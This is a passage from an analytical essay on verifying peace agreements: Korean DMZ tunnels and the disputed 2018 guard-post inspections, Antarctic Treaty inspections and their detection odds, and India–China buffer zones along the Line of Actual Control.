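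The physical evidence supports South Korea's claim that the North dug the tunnels, but some of the South's other claims about them are doubtful. South Korean officials have estimated that 30,000 soldiers an hour could pass through the third tunnel, which would mean more than eight men a second in a passage two metres wide. Soldiers walking two abreast at 1.5 metres a second, with 1.5 metres between ranks, would emerge at a rate of about 7,200 an hour. That many soldiers appearing behind the front line without warning would still be dangerous.

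No one outside North Korea knows how many tunnels the searchers missed. South Korea has kept looking but has announced no new ones since 1990. North Korea may have stopped digging or learned to dig where nobody was drilling.

### Twenty-two guard posts

In September 2018, as relations between South Korean president Moon Jae-in and North Korean leader Kim Jong-un improved, the two governments signed a military agreement to prevent accidental clashes. It set up no-fly zones near the line and halted hostile acts on land, at sea and in the air. The two armies also agreed to remove every guard post from the zone.

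The two armies planned to remove their guard posts in four steps, according to the *2018 Defense White Paper* from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense. Each army would remove the weapons and equipment, withdraw the soldiers, destroy the facilities completely, and then inspect the other's work. As a trial, they started with 11 posts on each side that were within a kilometre of an opposing post.

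By 10 November, according to the ministry, both armies had emptied all 22 posts, and the next day they began demolishing ten each. CGTN's *ROK, DPRK verify guard posts pullout across border* reported that each side kept one unarmed post for its historical value. The South mostly used excavators. The North announced when it would blow up its ten, and southern soldiers watched from across the line. The trial was small, especially for the North, which gave up about one post in fifteen. The South gave up more than one in six.

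The inspections took place on 12 December. Eleven southern teams of seven soldiers crossed the line in the morning, one team to each northern post, and eleven northern teams visited the southern posts in the afternoon. Live video showed them crossing the line together. *North, South Korea check work to ease tension in 'milestone' step* (Shin, 2018) reports that soldiers chatted and shared cigarettes. The southerners brought equipment like a stethoscope to listen for tunnels, and Moon's spokesman said that the North had not stopped them from using it and had "actively cooperated".

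Five days later the South's Joint Chiefs of Staff announced that the northern posts were out of action. They acknowledged some unresolved details, and UPI (2018) reported that inspectors had seen a few open gun slits inside an area that might have been mined. But the Joint Chiefs also said the teams had confirmed the demolition of the underground facilities, including connecting tunnels, and this claim caused trouble later.

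### What the inspectors could not see

The agreement lasted five years. In November 2023 North Korea launched a military spy satellite, and the South suspended part of the agreement in response. The North then renounced all of it and sent soldiers back to the posts. The South suspended the rest in June 2024.

South Korean cameras and thermal sensors detected the return almost at once. By 27 November the defence ministry had released photographs of northern soldiers at one of the posts. In January 2024 the defence minister, Shin Won-shik, said the speed of their return suggested the North had destroyed only what was visible above ground (The Korea Times, *Moon government accused of lax oversight of NK guard post demolition*, 2024). South Korean soldiers who had taken part in the inspections told the newspaper Chosun Ilbo that their side had never properly checked the underground parts.

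More detail came out that October through Yu Yong-weon, a lawmaker in the conservative party that opposes Moon's, who obtained an account from a member of the inspection teams. The Asia Business Daily's *Announcement of Mutual Verification on GP Withdrawal by Moon Government Was Fabricated* (2024) describes this account. According to the inspector, the North refused to show the teams any underground facilities or ammunition stores, and said the underground facilities did not exist. When the inspectors pointed to places that looked like disguised entrances, the North Koreans said they were springs or water tanks. Minefield signs, put up without notice, blocked other areas.

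A declassified ministry report that Yu released two weeks later supports the main point. The Korea Times' *Military fails to verify underground facilities in 2018 demolition* (2024) says that the inspectors found the ten posts mostly destroyed but had difficulty reaching anything underneath. In most cases the North denied that anything was there.

Yu added that the North could restore its posts in two or three months, while the South would need until 2033 and 150 billion won (about $109 million). But the South built its posts as large reinforced-concrete structures, which take a long time to replace, so the North might have rebuilt faster even if it had filled in every bunker.

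The original verification also has a reasonable defence. The trial was meant to stop soldiers a few hundred metres apart from shooting at each other by mistake. A bunker without men or guns poses no such risk, and the inspectors did confirm that both had gone. OhmyNews' *이 대통령 "북미대화, 평화체제 논의로 발전시킬 것"* (2026) reports a speech in which Moon argued that the two sides had needed the agreement because they did not fully trust each other.

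South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection then investigated the officials involved, at the request of retired generals, and referred the case to prosecutors, who looked into abuse of authority and falsification of official documents. In July 2025 the prosecutors decided not to indict any of the six suspects, who included two former defence ministers, according to Choi (2025), in *Prosecutors Clear Jeong Kyeong-doo and Seo Wook, Former Ministers*. A task force inside the board later concluded that board officials had leaked military secrets during the guard-post audit and another audit, and police raided the board in February 2026, as Choi (2026) reports in *Audit over 'West Sea Shooting' Suspected of Leaking Military Secrets*.

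None of this establishes whether bunkers survived under the posts. The prosecutors had to decide whether to charge officials with crimes, and the leak inquiry concerns how auditors handled secrets. Politics also makes the official findings harder to interpret. The audit began under a conservative president who had reason to discredit Moon, and the decision not to indict came seven weeks after an ally of Moon's party took office.

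On the present evidence, the inspectors verified that the posts were empty and wrecked above ground, but did not verify that nothing remained below. In December 2018, the government could accurately have announced the surface finding and added that the North denied having anything underground. Instead, it reported both claims with the same confidence, and when doubts arose, they also damaged the credibility of the surface finding, which was true.

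The negotiators could have avoided some of this. They had agreed on "complete destruction" of the facilities, yet in 2024 a defence ministry spokesman struggled to define demolition exactly. Each army could have handed over a plan of every post, including its underground rooms, before demolishing it. The agreement could also have let inspectors drill wherever they chose, since drilling had located the deep tunnels. The North might well have refused. The South would have learned something from a refusal, though not necessarily that the North was cheating, because an army that still has 150 such posts has other reasons to hide the layout of its bunkers.

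### The line loses its markers

The rest of the zone depends on soldiers knowing where the line is, which has become harder to tell. After the war the two sides put up 1,292 signs along it, nearly 200 m apart on average. Maintenance stopped in 1973, when northern troops fired on a southern repair party, and many of the signs have since rotted, fallen or become overgrown. Unlike China and India, which never agreed on a line, the Koreas have a map that both sides signed, but they now disagree about where it puts the line on the ground.

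This mattered less when few people went near the line. In April 2024, after declaring the two Koreas hostile states, the North began to fortify its side. Its soldiers have been laying mines, clearing vegetation and building walls, fences and roads. The South counted 17 crossings in all of 2025. In 2026 it counted about 20 in August, 30 in September, 30 in October and 10 in the part of November that Jeong's *North Korean troops cross military demarcation line 40 times since October* covers.

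Under the South's rules, soldiers broadcast a warning when northerners approach the line and fire warning shots once they cross it. Xinhua's *S. Korean military fires warning shots* (2026) reported that in the first such incident of 2026, in August, the northern soldiers went back after the shots. But crossings have continued despite daily warning shots, and Yu takes this as proof that the shots do not deter. The northern soldiers may also be crossing because they think they are on their own side.

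Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, claims that the South made 2,780 warning broadcasts and fired 201 warning shots (Bahk, 2026, *Seoul dismisses Pyongyang's criticism of border warning shots as 'groundless'*). She says the crossings are a pretext, while the South calls the warnings legitimate defence under the armistice. Both governments therefore agree that these encounters take place but disagree about which side of the line the northern soldiers were on.

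On 21 September two mines exploded in the zone near Paju and wounded three South Korean soldiers who were clearing a new patrol route. The South's military and the UN Command investigated together and concluded that the North had deliberately planted the mines south of the line. The UN Command called this a violation of the armistice (Yi, 2026, *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute*). North Korea denied responsibility and said the South had made up the findings to obstruct the North's fortification work.

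The mines were about 10 m south of the line, a small margin when the signs marking it once stood nearly 200 m apart. The South Korean defence minister says that nobody disputes where the line runs at that spot, which would make the case against the North much stronger. But both investigators belong to the same side of the armistice. In 1953 the commanders provided for teams with half their officers from each side, and a finding from such a team would have been much harder for the North to dismiss.

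On 23 October the South proposed military talks to confirm the exact position of the line, restore the military telephone links and prevent accidental clashes. It had made a similar offer the previous November and received no answer. Kim Hong-cheol, the southern official who made the new offer, said that troops on both sides act on their own understanding of where the line is (ABC News, *South Korea proposes military talks with North Korea*, 2026). Two days earlier, a North Korean marshal had denied any crossings and said that "our army knows where our borderline is better than any others".

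The North fired ballistic missiles a week after the offer (Euronews, *North Korea fires missiles as South seeks border talks*, 2026). By then both Koreas had written to the UN Security Council about the mines, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged them to reopen their communication channels. Kim Yo-jong rejected his appeal on 10 November and called him "prejudiced and irresponsible" (The Korea Times, *N. Korea rejects UN chief's call for inter-Korean dialogue after mine blast*, 2026). Two days later a South Korean presidential official said the only new northern activity in the zone was preparation for loudspeaker broadcasts, and that he saw little prospect of contact between North Korea and the United States at that month's Asia-Pacific summit (The Straits Times, *South Korea sees little prospect of US-North Korea contact around APEC*, 2026).

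## Antarctica: a continent open to inspection

In Korea the two sides had to investigate breaches together, and a joint finding needed the consent of the side under suspicion. When the United States negotiated a treaty to keep armies out of Antarctica in 1959, it insisted that each country be able to send inspectors on its own. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes this demand to the difficulties Americans had with multinational inspections during the Korean War. William Muntean, who wrote the article, led an American inspection in Antarctica in 2020, so he knows the system firsthand but is partly judging his own work.

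Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959, and it took effect in June 1961. It now has 58 members. Half of them are consultative parties, which make decisions under the treaty by consensus and are the only members entitled to inspect. Countries other than the original signatories must do substantial research in Antarctica to gain this status.

The treaty covers all land, ice and sea south of 60° S. The continent has an area of about 14 million km² and around 80 research stations, or one per 175,000 km², roughly the size of Uruguay.

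### How the articles fit together

Article I reserves Antarctica for "peaceful purposes only". It bans military measures, such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Soldiers may still come with their equipment to support research or do other peaceful work. The drafters needed this exception because armed forces owned many of the ships and aircraft that could reach the continent. But it makes the rule harder to check than a ban on all soldiers would be, because an inspector who meets an officer at a station must also find out what the officer does there.

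Article V of the Antarctic Treaty bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. It does not ban nuclear power, and the United States ran a small reactor at its McMurdo station from 1962 to 1972.

Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway claim parts of Antarctica. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap, and in 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British men landing at Hope Bay. Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, no country gives up its claim or recognizes another's. While the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does there can support or create a claim (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020).

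This removes most of the reward for the kind of small seizure that Altman studies. A country can already put a station anywhere in Antarctica, and it gains no title by building on land that another country claims.

Under this arrangement, the claimants could no longer keep foreigners off land they regarded as theirs. For Argentina, Chile, Australia and New Zealand, that land was uncomfortably close to home. According to CSIS, these four countries insisted on Articles I and V so that nobody could threaten their homelands from territory they claimed but could not administer.

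Article VII lets the members check all this. Inspectors may examine every station and installation, including its equipment, at any time, as well as ships and aircraft wherever they load or unload. The consultative parties may also observe any part of Antarctica from the air. Each member must tell the others in advance about its expeditions, its stations, and any military personnel or equipment it intends to send.

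Consensus applies only to what the consultative parties decide together. One of them can therefore inspect another's station even if the owner objects.

### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

The United States secretly considered making its own claim to territory in Antarctica for about two decades, until President Eisenhower gave up the idea in 1958. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) describes how Eisenhower then backed the State Department's proposal to invite the Soviet Union to the negotiations, despite his military chiefs' concerns. The argument for inviting the Soviets was that they already had people in Antarctica, who would stay either way.

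Washington also had a purpose beyond Antarctica. Its chief negotiator, Herman Phleger, told the Senate that inspections there would provide "practical experience" for future agreements on nuclear testing, surprise attack and disarmament. The Soviet Union was then refusing to admit inspectors to facilities on its own soil. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, regard Soviet consent to inspection in Antarctica as a breakthrough that paved the way for inspection in later treaties, including the 1967 treaty on outer space.

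Coe and Vaynman's point about what inspections give away may explain why Moscow treated Antarctica differently. A Soviet station on the Antarctic coast contained weather instruments, diesel fuel and a few dozen people, so Moscow risked little by opening it. This made the precedent weaker than Phleger hoped, because a government that opens its least sensitive buildings has not shown that it would open any others.

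New Zealand made the first inspection, of two American stations, in 1963. The United States made its own inspection tour in 1964, which included two Soviet stations. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told his inspectors to remember that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly, and the United States published their findings. Starting with an ally's stations and treating visits as routine made it easier to inspect a rival without accusing it of anything.

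### Sixty inspections, more or less

CSIS, citing the treaty's secretariat, counted 60 inspections up to early 2024, or about one a year, and credited 17 to the United States. In May 2024 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Ensure Environmental Protections* (2024) put the American total at 15. Muntean (2026), in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, describes an American visit in January 2026 as the sixteenth, which matches the White House count but not his own earlier figure. The totals probably differ because people can count a joint visit, or two trips in one season, in more than one way.

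The count of 60 also omits at least one inspection. CSIS dates the latest to February 2020, but the Australian Antarctic Program lists one in December 2023 that covered two stations and a French supply ship. Adding that inspection and the American one of 2026 would bring the total to 62, if the count of 60 was correct and no other country has inspected since.

Twelve countries took part in inspections in the first three decades and 22 in the next three. Britain has made only eight inspections, but they covered 138 sites, more than any other country has visited. Six of the eight were inside the area Britain claims, and Argentina and Chile have never inspected outside the areas they claim. The Soviet Union, which disliked inspections everywhere, seems to have made none, though Russia joined the United States for two in 2012. China made two, in 1990 and 2015.

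In 2020, Muntean's team visited three stations around the Ross Sea, as well as a protected area and a runway that Italy was building. The stations belonged to Italy, South Korea and China, whose station on Inexpressible Island was still under construction. The United States had given the other parties the inspectors' names in December 2019 but had not said where they were going. It told the three stations of the visit about 36 hours before the team reached the first one, and did not tell New Zealand, which claims the area.

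The inspectors saw every part of each station. They found no weapons, military equipment or explosives, and reported no violation of the rule on peaceful purposes. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, which the treaty permits. The team's main concern was that the Americans might have to rescue their neighbours in an emergency, so they urged the Chinese to keep in closer touch with the Italians and South Koreans. They also pressed China to complete its environmental assessment, which it did in October 2021.

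Australian inspectors had visited the Chinese site on 5 January 2020. One of them said in the Australian Antarctic Program's *Travel 10 000km across Antarctica by podcast* that nobody had restricted their access at any station, though they were "bristling with cameras". The two teams' findings support each other, but both teams saw the station, Qinling, while it was still being built. China opened it in February 2024, and a clean report from the construction stage is little evidence about equipment that arrived later.

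In January 2026 the Americans inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, on the other side of the continent. Five observers flew by helicopter to Russia's Progress station and spent just over three hours there, according to the Russian news agency TASS (2026). They looked at laboratories, the radio room, living quarters, and the power and water systems, and asked about the tractor convoys that supply another Russian station inland. The Russian polar institute, itself on the inspected side, said the visit confirmed that its work met international requirements.

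### The odds of catching a breach

Inspectors need ships or aircraft, fuel, good weather and somebody who speaks the station's language. A working paper by the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), records these difficulties and notes that some stations had never been inspected under the environmental rules. Australia replied that many of these were small summer camps and that it made sense to focus scarce inspections on large stations. Even large stations can go a long time between inspections. The Australians who went to France's Dumont d'Urville station in 2023 were the first inspectors there since 1995, and nobody inspected Russia's Molodezhnaya station on the ground between 1983 and 2020.

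Suppose, to use invented numbers, that inspectors visit a station once every ten years on average, on no fixed schedule, and have an even chance of noticing a breach on each visit. The chance of discovery in any one year is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Over ten years it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, by the same formula as for repeated looks at a strip of desert, and it reaches 95% after 59 years. With a visit every four years on average, the ten-year chance would be 74%.

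One inspection per station every ten years is a reasonable guess for the average, because one inspection a year that reached eight stations would cover all 80 in a decade. The assumed even chance of noticing a breach is much more arbitrary. Inspectors could hardly miss a missile battery, which its owner could not remove in 36 hours, but they could easily miss a computer that someone had switched off.

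The real odds are also better than these for large equipment, because inspectors are not the only people watching. Satellites photograph the stations, and many stations have neighbours. Seven countries have stations on King George Island alone. Everything also has to be brought in from outside. *China's Xuelong arrives in Antarctica for 43rd scientific expedition* (CGTN, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the icebreaker *Xuelong* was breaking through sea ice near Zhongshan station with more than 2,100 tonnes of supplies. A country that wanted a military base would need many such voyages over several summers, which would give other countries years of warning.

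Advance notices should help inspectors by telling them what to expect. Members are supposed to file them through an online system that the secretariat runs. CSIS found that only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report every year for a decade, and that the number filing had fallen by a fifth. China filed nothing from 2017 to 2022 but reported on the next two seasons. Many of the reports filed are incomplete.

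Sources disagree about how many countries give the compulsory notice of their military personnel and equipment. CSIS says almost none do. Szpak (2025), in *Antarctic Security and Adequacy of Legal Regulations*, says most do, and names Brazil, India, Japan, Peru and the United States among them.

At their annual meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, the consultative parties adopted a resolution recommending that governments "redouble efforts" to use the system, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Governments can ignore the recommendation without penalty, and the secretariat has no power to enforce it. The secretariat's yearly budget is less than $1.5 million, according to the South African outlet Daily Maverick.

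### Dishes, radars and runways

Recent suspicions concern equipment that any inspector can see. Satellites in polar orbits pass near the South Pole on every circuit, so an antenna in Antarctica can receive their data far more often than one near the equator. The data may be about sea ice or warships. Ground stations for navigation satellites make positioning more accurate for both fishing boats and missiles.

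Szpak, citing the New Zealand political scientist Anne-Marie Brady, reports two Chinese cases. In the 2007–08 season, military specialists helped build a pier and a high-frequency radar at Zhongshan, and the radar could reportedly interfere with American polar satellites. In 2013–14, a military logistics expert reportedly worked on BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. Analysts also suspect that Russia's navigation and space-research facilities in Antarctica might help it track missiles.

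China had acknowledged the work of 2007–08 publicly at home but left it out of its reports under the treaty. If the work was peaceful, China had no need to omit it, because soldiers may lawfully build a pier for scientists. The failure to give notice does not establish that the radar had a military purpose, since scientists commonly use high-frequency radar to study the upper atmosphere.

China intends to finish a sixth station, for 25 people, at Cox Point in West Antarctica in 2027. Russia plans to reopen its old Russkaya station, about 18 km away, and build a runway there for long-haul aircraft. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), published by the Warsaw think tank OSW Centre for Eastern Studies, argues that rivalry with the United States in space is one of Beijing's main reasons for being in Antarctica and that China's research facilities there play an important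 part in that rivalry.

When Qinling opened, China's foreign ministry said that it would serve science and cooperation and "help advance peace and sustainable development in the region". Some American writers accept at least China's legal case. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?* calls the Chinese and Russian cooperation lawful, but says even lawful activity could harm American interests. CIMSEC's *Increase Collaboration with South America to Protect U.S. Antarctic Interests* calls the cooperation "certainly not prohibited" and normal for a place where neighbours share the work. It still advises governments to monitor it.

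American inspectors in 2020 welcomed the Italian runway because flights to McMurdo that met bad weather could land there instead of turning back to New Zealand. A Russian runway would be just as useful to any pilot in trouble. Western governments worry about the Russian runway but not the Italian one because of who owns it, and inspection cannot resolve that concern.

Satellite dishes pose a harder problem than runways. An inspector can photograph a dish and see where it points, but its data may be used in an office in Beijing or Washington, which the treaty gives him no right to enter. More frequent visits would not help. CSIS suggests that governments add dual-use equipment to the forms they file, and it names American GPS and European Galileo alongside the Russian and Chinese systems. If each country also declared which satellites a dish served, inspectors and neighbours could compare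 the declaration with the dish's movements, though they still could not verify how the data was ultimately used.

### Oil, gas and 2048

The 1959 treaty did not cover mining. Its members banned it in an environmental protocol that they signed in 1991 and that came into force in 1998. According to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, the protocol prohibits all activities related to mineral resources except scientific research. The ban has no end date, although many people believe it expires in 2048. From that year any consultative party can call a conference to review the protocol, but lifting the ban would still need very broad agreement.

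Geologists send sound waves through the seabed and record the echoes both to look for oil and to study how a continent formed. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025) reports that Russia says it has carried out the "overwhelming majority" of marine surveys off East Antarctica, where there may be 70 billion tons of oil and gas. Russia has told the other members that the work is scientific. In February 2026 Jim Risch, chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, called it a violation. allAfrica's *Russia 'Violating Treaty' in Antarctic Oil, Gas Hunt Via Cape Town* adds that the Trump administration seemed unsure whether Russia had broken the treaty, the protocol or neither.

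The right of inspection is little use here. It covers ships only where they load or unload in Antarctica, and a survey ship can work at sea and return to its home port without doing either there. A better test would be whether Russia publishes its data, since scientists normally want others to see their results, while prospectors have reason to keep the best ones to themselves.

### Good inspection, or little to gain?

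The treaty has lasted for 65 years without any known attempt to turn Antarctica into a military base. One explanation is that inspections deter violations, because each country knows that others may visit, and also make countries worry less about what the others are doing. The Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy* makes the second point, that inspections reassure members that nobody is gaining an advantage by breaking the rules. A rumour about a secret base is much easier to dismiss if the people who spread it can go and look.

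The other explanation is that nobody has had much reason to cheat. Antarctica is far from almost everything an army might want to attack or defend, and a submarine can carry missiles closer to most targets and is much harder to find. American officials listed military interests among their reasons for considering a claim in 1939, but as Muntean points out, the Second World War showed that those interests were insignificant compared with interests elsewhere. Minerals are also cheaper to extract almost anywhere else than from under kilometres of ice or a stormy sea full of icebergs.

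Compliance at rarely inspected stations favours the second explanation. If fear of inspection kept countries honest, we would expect violations at stations that inspectors seldom reached. In 2020, Australian inspectors found the places they inspected, including Molodezhnaya, compliant with the treaty's fundamental requirements. No inspector had visited Molodezhnaya for 37 years. The Soviet Union or Russia could have broken the rules there in the 1980s and cleaned up since, but it is hard to see what they would have gained.

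Low value cannot fully explain why Antarctica has stayed peaceful, though, since Argentina and Britain came close to fighting over the Peninsula in the 1950s. Southern Thule, an uninhabited volcanic island that both countries claim, is worth as little as most of Antarctica but lies outside the treaty area, about 60 km north of 60° S. Argentina quietly set up a station there in 1976, and British forces removed it in 1982, at the end of the Falklands War. South of 60° S, both countries kept their stations and did not fight during that war. One island is weak evidence, especially since a larger war decided its fate, but the case suggests that freezing the claims mattered more than inspections, because it left countries with nothing to gain by seizing land of so little value.

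Coe and Vaynman's inequality shows how the two explanations fit together. If the gain from successful cheating (G) is no larger than the value of the deal (S), the condition for honesty holds even with no chance of detection. Members of the Antarctic Treaty can therefore get by with rare inspections and poor paperwork as long as there is little to gain from cheating. In the earlier numerical example, where G was three times S, cheating had to be detected at least 16% of the time. With gains that large, the 5% in the illustration would be far too low if each period in the model is a year.

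Inspection has probably played a supporting part by keeping suspicion down at low cost. Antarctica has stayed peaceful mainly because it has had nothing worth taking, and the treaty reinforced this by freezing claims and banning military bases. CSIS similarly says that the system keeps the peace partly by reducing the region's economic and military potential.

The disputes of recent years are consistent with this, since they concern the few things in Antarctica whose value may be rising, such as sites for satellite dishes and possible oil fields. The parties would struggle to tighten the rules once one of them had a strong reason to cheat. Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* reports that an overwhelming majority wanted to give emperor penguins special protection, but China and Russia blocked it. A country hiding something at a station could block new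 inspection rules in the same way. But it could not stop the others from using the right of entry they have had since 1961, and they could afford to use it much more than once a decade.

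## China and India: a line the two sides never agreed on

Unlike the two Koreas, India and China have never signed a map of the line between them. Their armies face each other across the Himalayas along the Line of Actual Control, which India says is about 3,500 km long. Each government claims large areas that the other holds. India claims Aksai Chin, a high desert in the west, and China claims the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh in the east. Until they settle those claims, the line only separates the ground each side holds and is not a border.

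In November 1959 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, proposed that both armies withdraw 20 km from the line of actual control in the west and from an old colonial boundary in the east. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, refused. He replied that the two governments disagreed about what territory each held, so a promise to keep the status quo would mean nothing when "the facts concerning the status quo are themselves disputed". Zhou repeated the offer during the war of 1962, after Chinese troops had advanced. Nehru called this a trick, because an army could advance 40 or 60 km and then offer to go back 20. China won the war and then withdrew its troops 20 km from a line it had drawn itself.

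### Rules that start from the line

The two governments first put the phrase into a treaty in the *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace and Tranquility* (1993). Neither side's activities may overstep the line, and anyone who crosses it must go back once the other side cautions them. Where the two sides differ about its course, they are to check it jointly "when necessary". They promised to keep forces near the line to a minimum and to reduce them to agreed ceilings, but left the ceilings and the means of verification for later talks.

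They also agreed that mentioning the line did not affect either side's claims. This made the agreement easier to sign, but it also meant that neither government had to decide which line it was promising to respect. The Antarctic Treaty also sets claims aside, but its members may go anywhere in Antarctica, so nobody needs to know where a claim ends.

In a second agreement, in 1996, the two sides listed weapons to reduce near the line, including tanks, missiles, guns of 75 mm or more and mortars of 120 mm or more. They agreed to avoid exercises there with more than a division (about 15,000 troops) and to give notice of any with more than about 5,000. Combat aircraft may not fly within 10 km of the line without permission. Within 2 km of it, neither side may open fire, carry out blasting, or hunt with guns or explosives.

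These distances are only as clear as the line they are measured from. Suppose the two sides' versions of the line lie 8 km apart. The ban on firing and blasting within 2 km of the line then covers different ground under each version, and the middle 4 km of the disputed ground falls outside the ban under both.

The limits on troop numbers pose a different problem. The governments have never announced any ceilings, so an observer who counted every soldier still could not tell whether either side had too many. In September 2020 India complained that China's massing of troops broke the 1993 and 1996 agreements (Chadha 2024, *Negotiating the India-China Standoff*), but it had no agreed figure to cite.

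### An attempt to exchange maps

In 1996 the governments also agreed to exchange maps showing where each thought the line ran. They started with the middle sector, the least contested, and officials exchanged maps of it in Beijing on 13–14 November 2000, as a minister told the Parliament of India. In March 2002 India's foreign minister announced that the two sides would exchange sample maps of the western sector by the end of the year and start on the eastern sector early in 2003. By late November they were going to miss the first deadline, according to Outlook India's *Fearful Asymmetry*. The exercise ended in 2003, according to a statement on the website of the Embassy of India in Sweden.

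India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, later blamed China for this in a speech that The Morung Express reported in *China in illegal occupation of 38,000 sq km of Indian land*. China's ambassador in New Delhi said in 2020 that clarifying the line would create new disputes. His argument had some merit, though it also suited his government. Shivshankar Menon, an Indian diplomat who worked on the 1993 agreement, wrote that exchanging maps gave both sides a reason to exaggerate their claims. A government that drew a modest line would have conceded territory before negotiations began.

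### The walk to Charding La

For example, until 2020 Indian troops walked up to Charding La, a pass near Demchok in eastern Ladakh, once or twice a year. They regarded the pass as the limit of their own territory, so they considered the walk an ordinary patrol. Chinese troops tried to block them and failed. Chadha reports that China put up tents on the Indian side of the pass a couple of years before 2020, and that in 2020 its troops stopped Indian patrols lower down, where two streams meet.

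China's behaviour suggests that it puts the line at or below that junction. If so, China would consider an Indian patrol walking up to the pass to be on Chinese territory from the junction onward. A Chinese commander would likewise think a patrol coming down from the pass was still on China's side, while the Indians would see it cross the line as soon as it started downhill. A satellite record of both patrols would not settle who had intruded.

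Neither army can easily stop patrolling, because each uses patrols to show that it holds ground where it has no post. Altman's point about imprecise red lines applies to both sides here, because each can take a little ground and sincerely say that it already held it.

### Galwan

In April 2020 China diverted troops from an exercise in Tibet towards eastern Ladakh, and India sent reinforcements. Senior commanders met on 6 June and agreed on steps to separate their forces. On the night of 15 June soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with stones and clubs. India's foreign minister said that Indian soldiers had been carrying firearms but had followed the established practice of not using them in face-offs, which was based partly on the 1996 agreement.

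These were the first deaths on the frontier since 1975. India lost Colonel Santosh Babu and 19 of his soldiers, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Text of Raksha Mantri Shri Rajnath Singh's Statement in Lok Sabha* (2020). The minister said in the same statement, which Rediff covered in *China occupies 38,000 sq km in Ladakh* (2020), that Indian soldiers had also inflicted casualties. China gave no figure until February 2021, when it announced four dead and one seriously injured. Unofficial estimates of the Chinese dead are much higher.

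India says Chinese troops tried to build structures just across the line and turned violent when Indian soldiers stopped them. China says the Indians crossed the line and attacked Chinese personnel on China's side. India called China's claim to the valley exaggerated and inconsistent with China's past position. A neutral witness might have established who struck first, but not whose territory the fight took place on.

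The restraint on firearms probably saved lives. The rule about pulling back when cautioned did not help, because each side thought the other side had to leave.

### Five places where patrols stopped

Over the next two years the armies separated in one place after another. Each time, both sides pulled back and stopped patrolling the ground between them. No third party patrols these buffer zones, so the two armies check the zones themselves.

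The widths in the table come mostly from the Vivekananda International Foundation, an Indian think tank that defends the arrangements and argues that the distances had to vary with the terrain. The higher figure for Pangong lake comes from The Wire. The "fingers" there are mountain spurs that run down to the shore.

| Place | When the armies separated | Reported width | What changed for patrols |
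|---|---|---|---|
| Galwan valley | July 2020 | About 4 km | India stopped going to Patrolling Point 14 |
| Pangong lake, north bank | February 2021 | 8 to 10 km | India stopped going east to Finger 8, and China west to Finger 4 |
| Pangong lake, south bank | February 2021 | No single figure | India left heights it had occupied in August 2020 |
| Gogra | August 2021 | About 5 km | India lost access to Point 17A |
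| Hot Springs | September 2022 | Not announced | India lost access to Point 15 |

On the north bank of Pangong, India puts the line at Finger 8 and China puts it at Finger 4, so the buffer covers ground that each can regard as entirely on its own side. This is why both governments could accept the buffer, and why Indian critics could accurately say that it lay on ground India used to patrol.

India also gained something to trade at the end of August 2020, when its troops occupied heights south of the lake, overlooking a Chinese garrison. Chadha finds reasonable support for Indian officials' claim that this surprised China and brought it back to negotiations, although he interviewed only the Indian side. Within two weeks, the foreign ministers had agreed on the first joint statement of the crisis.

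### The Indian case against the buffers

Even when both armies leave a buffer zone on equal terms, one can lose more than the other. Indian patrols had covered larger areas than Chinese ones before the two sides pulled back, according to Open Magazine's *Resumption of Indian Patrolling Along LAC Reduces Salience of Buffer Zones*. By August 2021, The Diplomat was reporting in *Indian and Chinese Troops Disengage from Gogra* that the zones were taking in ground formerly under Indian control.

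The best-known criticism came from P. D. Nitya, the police chief of India's Leh district. In January 2023 she wrote that India had lost its presence at 26 of the 65 patrolling points in eastern Ladakh, according to NDTV's *India Has Lost Presence In 26 Of 65 Patrol Points* (2023). She called these places "informal buffer zones" and warned that China might later claim them (Scroll.in, *India has lost access to 26 of 65 patrolling points*). The agreed buffers account for only part of that loss, because some of the points were in Depsang, a plain further north where Chinese troops were blocking the way.

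Herders lost land too. Konchok Stanzin, a local councillor, said that the buffer at Hot Springs covered the main winter grazing ground. He also said that Indian troops had left Patrolling Point 16, which they had held for about 50 years (NDTV's *Territory Gone, Grazing Ground Now Buffer Zone*). Nitya's paper describes Indian soldiers in disguise keeping herders away from high pastures in case the Chinese objected, a practice that gives up more ground than the army agreed to.

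By 2023 the width of a buffer had itself become a territorial question, and the two sides could not agree on a buffer in Depsang. An Indian official quoted by The Wire said that China wanted one 15 to 20 km wide that year, inside what India regards as its territory, and that India offered 3 to 4 km.

### Patrols resume, and trouble moves east

On 21 October 2024 India announced an agreement on patrols in Depsang and Demchok, the area that includes Charding La. Both armies would withdraw from their blocking positions, and patrols could start again. Indian army sources told reporters that each side would notify the other before sending a patrol, which removes much of the danger without deciding where the line runs. Bhat (2026), in *Sino-Indian transactions of territory and trade*, credits the deal with restoring India's access to Patrolling Points 10 to 13 in Depsang. The older buffers remained,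 and in December 2024 neither side was patrolling them.

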